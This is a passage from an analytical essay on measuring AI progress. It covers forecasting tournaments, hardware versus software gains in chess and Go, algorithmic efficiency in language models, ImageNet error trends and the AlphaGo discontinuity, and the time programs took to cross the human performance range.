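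| Tournament | Questions | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 would mean about 1 per cent less. The two intervals do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The four tournaments before 2026 showed no clear trend, and a straight line fitted to their scores would not have predicted the improvement.

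Bots did better as a team than individually, though adding weak bots made the team worse. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately on the 99 questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team.

Metaculus also runs 65 bots of its own with different models but the same instructions, which keeps the supporting software roughly constant. This makes them suitable for tracking progress in the models themselves. The bot using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranked first among them. In the open tournament, however, none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten, for the first time since the series began in 2024. Seven of the ten leading bot makers were hobbyists, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. Supporting software now seems to improve bots' performance a good deal.

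When it launched this series under its present name in February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its users' combined forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. In May, models with standard instructions were approaching the users' combined forecast but had not passed it. In July, Astral Codex Ten estimated the best specially built systems' score at about 31, compared with 36 for top Pros, and expected these systems to catch up in about six months. That estimate assumed that such systems were nine months ahead of plain models, an assumption that was about nine months old.

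#### The Metaculus Cup of September 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions ranged from the price of oil to whether a virus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

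The win is impressive, but the cup is not a strict test of machines against the best people, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, as Hindustan Times notes. Points go to those who are closest to the truth for longest, which may favour a bot that can update its forecasts at any hour. With so many entrants, luck also strongly affects who comes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournament successes to exhibition results. Its author has been working with Preseen, which came third in the spring cup, so he had no obvious reason to play down these successes.

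The live results make it likely that the best systems are about level with the best human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months, but they don't show that machines are clearly ahead. The human baseline is also no longer fixed. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, treats his company's AI as another professional and uses its forecasts to improve his own. If the Pros do the same, better machines will raise the human score too, and the gap between their scores will understate the machines' progress.

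The cup covers four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years. Conditional questions, such as how electing one party would change the chance of a stock market crash, also seem harder for them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that people there still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters.

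### Weather forecasts, scored every day

Glenn Brier, a US meteorologist, proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts, where much better data is available. Every day for decades, weather services have predicted the same quantities, such as temperature, air pressure and rainfall, for the same places and the same number of days ahead. Instruments then measure what happened, so nobody has to write new questions or argue about the answers. A good forecasting method also keeps working when traders act on its forecasts, because they may change the price of wheat but not the rainfall.

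Some months are still harder to predict than others. Forecasters allow for this with a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain for the time of year:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score)

If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Measured against this reference score, a weather service that scores 0.126 on the same days has a skill of 0.4. The reference can be calculated the same way for 1980 and 2026, which makes it far steadier than a panel of human experts.

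Weather forecasting also produces more results to score. One forecast a day for ten towns gives 3,650 a year, compared with 99 questions in the Metaculus comparison. If the results were all independent, the margin of error would be about a sixth as wide. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring towns and successive days tend to have similar weather, but each further year adds another 3,650 results. A weather service can also test a new program on stored measurements from a past year. If the program learns from past weather, the testers have to keep that year out of its training data, or the test will again have look-ahead bias.

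Such a series can show steady progress that fund returns would not, although faster computers will account for part of it. It also has an approximate limit, because weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, as tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they dominate. Nobody knows where that limit lies for elections and wars. If scores on ForecastBench stop improving, the programs may have stopped getting better, or they may already be predicting nearly everything about those events that anyone could.

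## Separating better programs from faster computers and more data

A record of rising performance doesn't show what caused the improvement. Programmers may have found better algorithms (the methods a program uses), or old methods may have run on faster computers or learned from more examples. All of these take money and effort. Grace notes that the US Department of Defense's yearly spending on biometrics grew from $376.8 million to $769.7 million between the 2007 and 2011 fiscal years, so some progress in face recognition may have come from more people working on it. Even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders don't know how many hours that person spent on it or how many ideas came from other programs.

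### Holding the computer fixed

The simplest way to remove the effect of computing power is to run every program on the same machine, as the competitions for puzzle solvers did in 2007 and 2009. Among problems that appeared in both years, the best solving time fell by an average of 25 per cent, which faster computers can't explain. By 2011 the average had fallen by another 59 per cent, but the organisers had switched to newer processors with more memory. Grace thinks the hardware change was too small to explain the faster improvement, though nobody measured its effect.

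Testers can also rerun old programs. On CCRL's hardware-adjusted list, the version of Komodo that led in 2013 was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Better software therefore added an average of roughly 37 points a year, although most of the gain came in a single jump.

### Rating points per doubling

Another method is to estimate how much of the total improvement came from faster computers and subtract it. This requires knowing how many rating points a program gains when its computing power doubles.

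In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson measured how much a chess program improves when it searches deeper. He played versions of his program Belle against each other, each searching a different number of levels, where a level is one move by one side. Each extra level added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000, but less above 2000, which was about the strength of the best programs in 1980. Searching one level deeper in the same time takes a computer roughly six times as fast, so between 1400 and 2000 each doubling of speed added 200 / log₂ 6, or about 77 points.

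Suppose computing power doubles every two years. If each doubling adds 77 points, hardware would account for about 38 of the 50 points a year that chess programs gained, and better software for the other 12. If each doubling adds only 30 points, hardware would account for 15 and software for 35. Grace's evidence doesn't rule out either figure. From the CCRL ratings and the Swedish change of computer in 2008, she estimated that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and doubling their speed adds 0 to 30. The usual figure on chess forums for doubling the speed was 60. She calls such estimates very noisy and concludes only that they are consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress.

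Go programs gained more per doubling. MoGo, a leading program in 2008, chose its moves by playing out many random continuations of the game. Each doubling of the number of continuations added about 100 points, enough to give a program a 64 per cent chance of beating itself at half the computing power. The gains shrank as the number grew. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly found a similar pattern in their program Pachi in 2011, and Pachi gained less when the extra power came from separate computers without fast shared memory. The MoGo study also tested a weaker program, FatMan, which needed 1,024 continuations to play as well as MoGo with 64.

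### Old and new programs on each other's computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for a cleaner experiment. He wanted to distinguish software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because it was designed for bigger machines. He proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. The first would find how little computing power the new program needs to equal the old one running on its original computer. The second would find how much the old program needs to equal the new one running on a modern computer.

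hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran several tests in reply. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In the same period, good home processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Better software was therefore worth five doublings and better hardware three, so hardware supplied three-eighths of the gain.

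hippke puts the hardware share at 30 to 50 per cent. The upper figure comes from giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power, which closed 189 of the 379 points between the two versions on CCRL's list. But CCRL largely evens out differences in hardware, so the 379 points already leave out most of the gain from faster computers. Adding the 189 points gives a total of 568, of which hardware supplied a third. All the games were fast ones, so the result may not hold at tournament speed.

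For a longer comparison, hippke used Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 points behind, at 2689. Rebel's rating on a 1994 computer had been 2415, so about 200 times the computing power added 274 points. This is 23 per cent of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish on a new one. However, Rebel's old rating came from the Swedish list and Stockfish's came from another list. If the two scales differ by 100 points, hardware's share of the gain could be from 16 to 28 per cent.

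hippke explains the lower share by diminishing returns, since each further doubling of computing power adds fewer points. Rebel's author also couldn't have tuned it for a machine that didn't exist yet, which is the effect Christiano wanted to measure. Stockfish 13 needed to examine only 20,000 positions per move to equal Rebel examining 16 million, a factor of 800. Nobody ran the opposite match. At Rebel's average gain of 36 points per doubling, making up 941 points would take 26 doublings, or tens of millions of times the computing power, and diminishing returns would raise the figure further. The size of the software improvement therefore depends enormously on the level of play at which it is measured.

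Neural networks make it even harder to separate better programs from faster computers, because a program that runs on a slow computer may have been trained on a very fast one. In the discussion of Christiano's question, one commenter pointed out that KataGo can play at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while looking almost no moves ahead. The commenter credited modern hardware, which made training such networks practical, rather than new algorithms. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old program's makers had available, which would exclude most of a program built on a trained network.

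### Why estimates of the hardware share differ

Grace concluded that, across her six areas, gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. If these gains are additive, hardware supplied between half and two-thirds of the total. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the figure "with low confidence" and notes that the evidence ends in 2013. Chess, Go and the hand-picked physics simulations provided most of the support for the figure.

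Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. Grace's range falls within theirs, but the two studies use different measures of computing power's contribution. Thompson, Ge and Manso find a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go for every tenfold increase in computing power. The table converts these figures and the earlier ones to the same unit.

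| Evidence | Points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Belle, below a rating of 2000 | about 77 |
| MoGo | about 100, then falling |
| Stockfish 3, given 8 times the power | 63 |
| Rebel 6, given about 200 times the power | 36 |
| Chess programs over time (Thompson, Ge and Manso) | 73 |
| Go programs over time (Thompson, Ge and Manso) | 74 |

At the historical rate, 200 times the computing power should have added about 557 points to Rebel's rating, but it added 274. Most of the difference is probably because the historical record includes new programs written for each generation of computers, while Rebel stayed the same. Thompson, Ge and Manso count the algorithms needed to use more computing power as part of computing power's contribution, but in an experiment with a fixed program, those algorithms count as software progress.

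Historical comparisons can also give hardware too much credit because software improved at the same time. David Levy and Monty Newborn found that between 1978 and 1989 the best chess programs gained 200 rating points for each extra level that faster hardware let them search. Grace finds it implausible that hardware caused all of that gain, because programmers would then have achieved almost nothing in eleven years.

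The gain for a fixed program is the right figure for deciding whether to buy a faster computer for an existing program. To work out how progress would have gone if computers had stopped improving in 1990, we need the wider estimate, because many later algorithms would have been useless on 1990 computers.

### More training data with the same method

A speech or face recognition program can improve by learning from more examples, with no change to its algorithm or computer. In two studies of news transcription that Grace cites, the word error rate fell by a roughly constant amount each time the training data grew by a given factor. Roger Moore extrapolated such trends to an error rate of zero and estimated that reaching it would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. The extrapolation is too uncertain for a useful forecast, but the measured trends show that a team with more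 recordings could beat a team with a better method. Grace found similar effects in recognising faces and objects. To compare methods fairly, a tester has to train them all on the same data.

The 2012 ImageNet contest shows how hard it is to tell from a winning score how much the program, the computers and the data each contributed. Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of about 15 per cent, while everyone else had about 25. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, told a colleague of Grace's that the method was well established. He credited the result to a very efficient version for graphics processors, a large set of training images and eight months of trying out adjustments.

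Later researchers instead fixed the level of performance and measured how much computing power was needed to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a network to the standard of Hinton's entry fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

### Language models: which improvement comes first

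Researchers now measure language models in the same way, usually defining algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the name is misleading, because it covers every improvement not explained by more computing power, including better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They trained small models using combinations of published training recipes (the network's design and training settings) and public collections of web text, both from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. The table shows how many times less computing power each combination needed to match the 2019 recipe with the 2019 data.

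| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7 | about 15 |

The last figure, about 15, comes from their joint estimate of a 1.57-fold improvement each year for six years. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give 44, far more than 15, so the two gains overlap. If the recipe changes first, it contributes a factor of 3.7 and the data then add a factor of about 4. If the data change first, they contribute a factor of 12 and the recipe adds only about 1.25. Measured in doublings, the share due to data is therefore anywhere from about half to nine-tenths, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that much work on recipes served to make large training runs possible at all.

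Some algorithms give their full benefit only on large machines. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, which is well below that of the largest training runs. At that level, the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together accounted for 88 per cent of an estimated 3,360-fold gain from algorithms since 2012, again measured in doublings. For a very small training run, the gain from all algorithms might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that faster hardware would give in ten years.

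The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the 3,360 figure is a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a total of over 20,000 from the same line of work, for a training run about eight times as large. The experiments also left out improvements in data. Patel and Han's 2019 recipe already used a Transformer, so their work couldn't show the gain from replacing the LSTM and doesn't contradict these experiments.

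The yearly rate also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same newer design. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against ordinary Transformers is zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates yearly gains of four- to eightfold using two generations of Meta's Llama models as references, but some of its margins of error run from no gain to a tenfold gain. It had too little data to test whether the rate depends on the size of the training run.

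Similar rates of improvement don't necessarily confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold improvement a year measure different things. Two concern the efficiency of training a model, and the third concerns the efficiency of running one. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, can make models more efficient to run. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the larger model, which DistilBERT needed in order to learn so efficiently.

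Epoch AI's survey found estimates of software progress in the main stage of training ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Many are based on the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any one time. If the developers with the most computing power also have the best methods, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one prominent estimate. The survey gives a guess of about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty.

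## Fitting a trend, measuring a jump and comparing with people

Someone tracking progress can ask whether it is speeding up or slowing down without knowing what caused it. The answer often depends on the scale of the chart. The ImageNet contest is a good example because its winning error rate fell so far. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The *top-five error* is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

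| Year | Winning program | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC's entry | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox's entry | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The scores up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), and the later ones from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The categories changed in 2011 and again in 2012, but their number and the amount of training data stayed the same. AlexNet, the entry from Hinton's team, had an error rate of 16.4 per cent when trained only on the contest's photographs and 15.3 per cent when extra ones were added, so compilations may use either figure.

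### Three scales, three answers

The next table gives three measures of the same progress. The number of halvings a year is log₂(old error / new error) divided by the number of years. The last column uses the average number of photographs per mistake, which rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 44 in 2017.

| Period | Fall in error, percentage points a year | Halvings of the error a year | Rise in photographs per mistake, per year |
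|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 5.9 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| 2012–2015 | 4.3 | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| 2015–2017 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 8.2 |

Progress slowed throughout in percentage points and sped up throughout in photographs per mistake. In halvings, it first sped up and then slowed.

Sarah Constantin claimed in a 2017 essay that progress in image recognition was slowing down. She later withdrew the claim in an added note, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent and gains in percentage points must shrink as programs approach it. On a logarithmic scale, she found roughly steady progress from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

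Grace argues that when progress slows on one measure, it always speeds up on some other, so the choice of scale should depend on the question. In machine translation, gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk, but one more point probably makes a program much more useful at 90 per cent accuracy than at 30. Percentage points matter to someone correcting a program's mistakes by hand, because they show how much work is left, while someone who wants to leave the program unattended cares more about how long it runs between mistakes.

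A scale used for forecasting should at least rule out impossible results. Extending the 2010–2012 trend as a constant yearly fall in percentage points gives an error rate of −1.3 per cent in 2015. Extending it with a constant halving time gives 7.3 per cent, which is possible but twice the actual figure.

A claim of acceleration is more convincing when several measures support it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 report that looked for a recent acceleration in AI on four metrics and found strong evidence of it on three. Epoch attributes the acceleration to models that reason at length before answering.

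### Saturation and faulty labels

ImageNet's organisers retired the classification contest once the winning error rate fell below 2.5 per cent. Many tests saturate sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which makes long-run trends hard to study.

Saturation can begin before a program reaches a perfect score, because some of the labels are wrong. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a review by an independent researcher, estimates that about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The winning program's error rate could still fall below that, because a program gets five guesses per image and one of them may match a wrong label.

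The review also describes how the developers of a 2016 entry sorted its mistakes. The program's error rate was 3.3 per cent, but only 43 per cent of its mistakes were clearly its fault. In the other cases, the label was wrong, described something minor in the picture, or meant nearly the same as the program's guess, such as "desktop computer" for "monitor". Even a better program could not reliably avoid these other mistakes, which make up about 1.9 percentage points of the error rate.

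If no program could get its error below a floor of 1.9 per cent, the avoidable error was 14.5 per cent in 2012, 1.67 in 2015 and 0.35 in 2017. On that assumption, progress sped up slightly after 2015, from 1.04 to 1.13 halvings of the avoidable error a year. With a floor of 1.5 per cent, it slowed from 0.95 to 0.73. Nobody knows the floor that precisely, so we can't tell from the last part of the series whether progress sped up or slowed.

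Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024) continues the record with top-one accuracy, which counts only a program's first guess. This measure leaves more room for improvement than top-five accuracy, but the two shouldn't be plotted on the same line. The data stop in July 2024 because they come from Papers with Code.

### More entrants, better records

The best result to date can improve simply because more people are trying. The first three ImageNet contests attracted 21 teams in all, while the 2014 contest alone had 36 teams, which submitted 123 entries. The published tables list only each team's best score.

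Suppose error rates across teams follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four percentage points. On average, the best of six teams will be 5.1 points below the mean, and the best of twenty will be 7.5 points below it. Increasing the number of teams from six to twenty would therefore reduce the lowest error rate by about 2.4 points, even if the typical team had not improved.

Those are roughly the numbers of teams in the main classification contest in 2012 and 2014. The record error fell by 9.7 points between those years, so extra entrants could explain only a minor part of the fall. The median team's error also fell, from 27 to about 14 per cent. Luck in the choice of test photographs mattered even less than the number of entrants, because there were 100,000 photographs and GoogLeNet's 99.9 per cent interval was only about 0.3 points either way.

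### Measuring a jump in years

A *discontinuity* is a jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates it as follows:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

Suppose ratings have been rising by 50 points a year, and a new program beats the last record by 250 points after one year. The program is 200 points ahead of the trend. At the old rate, a 250-point gain would take five years instead of one, so the jump is 250 / 50 − 1 = 4 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that if a record stands still for a decade and then catches up with its old trend, the catch-up doesn't count as a jump.

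The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the earlier trend takes judgment. AI Impacts' researchers judged by eye whether a series was linear or exponential and where the current trend began. They then calculated the average rate of progress between that trend's first and last points. If progress suddenly sped up, they generally waited for a third point before treating the faster rate as a new trend. They called a jump "robust" only if the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend.

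The size of AlexNet's jump depends heavily on these choices. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it at three years on the raw error rate, four on a logarithmic scale and six on the reciprocal of the error rate. The raw figure is based on the error rate falling 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 and 9.4 points the next year. The same calculation would give 1.5 years if the 2011 winner's error had been one point lower, and 6.4 years if it had been one point higher. AlexNet was clearly a large improvement, but the size of the jump in years is very uncertain because there were only two earlier results, whose categories also differed.

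#### Jumps in chess and other technologies

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the Swedish chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and the four-year jump of 2008 was the only notable one. At 50 points a year, a ten-year jump would require a gain of 550 points in one year.

Much larger jumps have occurred elsewhere, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020.

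| Measure | Cause | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight of explosive | Nuclear weapons | about 7,000 years |
| Speed of a message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new material, 1987 | 140 years |
| Record speed in flight | A jet aircraft, 1956 | 19 years |
| Energy of particle accelerators | – | none over 10 years |

Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred years. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century. The researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat these shares only as a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump in general.

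Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Of 16 such trends, 13 had a jump of at least ten years, compared with two of the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for. Nuclear weapons, for instance, greatly increased the energy released per kilogram but did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. Jumps in AI might likewise be larger in isolated scores than in how useful the systems are, though six trends are too few to establish a rule.

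The size of even a huge jump can depend on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster. Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also exaggerates those that follow slow periods. If a measure has barely changed for centuries, almost any improvement will count as centuries of progress. Most records of AI progress are short and show rapid change, so this method will rarely produce such large numbers for them.

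### Did AlphaGo break the trend in Go?

AI Impacts' 21 case studies didn't include Go. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* quotes a list of research ideas in which AI Impacts called progress in Go, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check.

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the president of the British Go Association called its victory a "large, sudden jump in strength". *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, as arguing that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though it contained very little new technology. The techniques it built on had appeared gradually, he argued, but a graph of playing strength would not have shown the same gradual progress. If he is right, steady technical progress doesn't guarantee steady progress in what machines can do.

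The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disputed how sudden AlphaGo's advance was. He argues in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a fair comparison has to allow for hardware, training data and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Apart from a Facebook program with 64 graphics processors, he found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors. The smallest version of AlphaGo, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen.

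In DeepMind's tests, extra hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. That is at least 800 points over eight doublings in the number of graphics processors, or about 100 points per doubling, similar to MoGo's gain in 2008. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook. Brundage adds that other programs were already improving quickly with neural networks. Facebook's program had risen by two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

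His point about data has held up less well. AlphaGo had trained on games between people, and he thought a program that could do without them would be more impressive. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that the next year a version trained only by playing itself won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

The two sides partly measure different things. Brundage's evidence makes it doubtful that AlphaGo was far ahead of what other programs could have done with the same resources. But anyone predicting when a machine would beat the world's best player had to predict the resources too, and without adjusting for them, AlphaGo was probably ahead of the trend. Brundage allows that it may have been a few years early by that measure. He suggested running Zen or Crazy Stone on hardware comparable to AlphaGo's, which would have tested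 his argument directly.

### From beginner to champion

Brundage noticed that extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He took this as a hint that human skill covers only a small part of the possible range. If so, a machine might overtake the best people soon after it could beat the worst. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, the writer Scott Alexander says he found this kind of argument convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that programs had usually improved gradually.

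The table gives estimates from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace's study of Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020).

| Task | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
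| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956, or by 1961 | 1994 | about 38, or over 33 |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

AI Impacts also estimates that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Progress was faster on Atari games. According to Brundage, programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015, and soon averaged about six times the human score.

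#### How firm the dates are

The chess estimate starts with a 1957 program rated at around 800, about beginner level. That rating comes from a chart, apparently unsourced, in a 1999 book by Hans Moravec. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The estimate ends in 2006, when a program's Swedish rating first passed the highest human rating, although Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computers therefore took between 40 and 56 years to go from beginner to champion level, depending on the dates chosen.

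The definition of a beginner matters more. If the starting point is an average player, rated 1500, programs had passed it by 1984, when the Swedish list began at 1631, so the period is at least 22 years. Ratings were rising by about 50 points a year, so a 100-point error in matching the Swedish scale to human ratings would move the end date by only two years.

For Go, the starting date is less certain than the end date. The first program dates from 1968, but Grace doesn't know how well it played, and the early ratings are informed guesses, so the crossing could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years. Even if the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie in May 2017 was not really better than him, the version that appeared in October probably was.

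The evidence for draughts is the weakest. AI Impacts relied mostly on Wikipedia, where it found discrepancies. Arthur Samuel's program appeared on television in 1956, and a later history by Jonathan Schaeffer credits it with beating novices easily. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called one of the country's foremost players, although his tournament results didn't support that. The program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley, but became champion in 1994 when he withdrew because of illness after six draws. In 2007 researchers proved how to guarantee a draw from the starting position, so one could also end the series that year, after about 51 years.

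None of these uncertainties is large enough to reduce the crossing to a few years, but they make the exact figures too imprecise for comparing one game with another. Poker seems to fit the same pattern. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* finds that programs took 18 years to go from above average to unbeatable at limit Texas hold 'em, not counting the earlier progress from beginner level.

#### Whose eyes on ImageNet

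The three-year figure for ImageNet depends much more on which people are tested. To set the untrained level, AI Impacts' researchers tried the task themselves and asked a few friends to try it. The five participants had error rates from 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19 per cent. They had no time limit and stopped when they ran out of patience.

The usual trained human baseline, an error rate of 5.1 per cent, comes from one person who studied the categories, practised on several hundred photographs and then labelled 1,500 more. A second trained person had an error rate of 12.0 per cent. Russakovsky and colleagues also give a more optimistic estimate of 2.4 per cent. The next table shows when a contest winner first beat each figure.

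| Human standard | Error | First beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest untrained person | 26% | 2011 |
| Median untrained person | 19% | 2012 |
| Second trained person | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best untrained person | 11% | 2014 |
| First trained person | 5.1% | 2015 |
| "Optimistic" human estimate | 2.4% | 2017 |

Programs took one year to go from matching the best untrained person to matching the first trained one, and six years to go from matching the weakest untrained person to reaching the optimistic estimate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* divides the same series differently. It counts the 5.1 per cent error, which AI Impacts uses for a highly trained person, as average. It counts twice that error as a beginner's level and half of it as superhuman.

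Sources disagree on which program first passed the trained human baseline. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a Microsoft paper from February 2015, had already claimed the result with an error rate of 4.94 per cent. The human error rate was measured on 1,500 photographs, which gives it a 95 per cent margin of about 1.1 points either way, far larger than the Microsoft program's lead. ResNet's later error rate of 3.57 per cent is outside that margin.

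Microsoft's researchers warned that their result didn't show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. People made mistakes on ImageNet largely because they didn't know a category existed or confused similar ones, such as the set's 120 breeds of dog. Someone who was excellent at recognising everyday objects could still do badly. The trained labeller needed 13 example photographs beside each category name to do the task at all.

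These differences help explain why programs crossed the human range so much faster on ImageNet than on the other tasks. The range of human skill at chess is wide because some people devote their lives to it, but hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories. Programs had also been classifying images since at least 1998, so they took more than 14 years to reach beginner level.

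The choice of human standard matters for current systems too. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, although two of them led its capability index.

### An old forecast and its outcome

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in 2015. Brundage counts the forecast as one year off, which fits AlphaGo's victory over Lee in 2016. Grace's date of 2017 would make it two years off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected the milestone to take about another decade, so in this case extrapolating the trend proved more accurate than an expert's judgement.

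Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. Progress on the KGS server slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that anyone who repeated the exercise around the start of 2015 would probably have chosen a later date, making the forecast worse despite the newer data. The slowdown and DeepMind's much larger project were both departures from the trend, and they partly cancelled out. This is also only one forecast, and people are more likely to remember forecasts that came close.

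The size of the miss was reasonable. If programs gain about a stone a year, a one-stone error in the strength needed to beat the best player moves the predicted date by about a year. If progress were slower, the same error would move it by several years. A fitted trend can therefore give a useful estimate for the next few years if the target is on the same scale as the data, the test isn't close to saturation, and people keep adding hardware and effort at about the usual rate. The KGS ranks of 2011 contained no information about whether a large company would take up Go. To allow for that, a forecaster had to estimate separately how much stronger the existing programs would become with a hundred times the hardware.

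## From many tasks to overall progress

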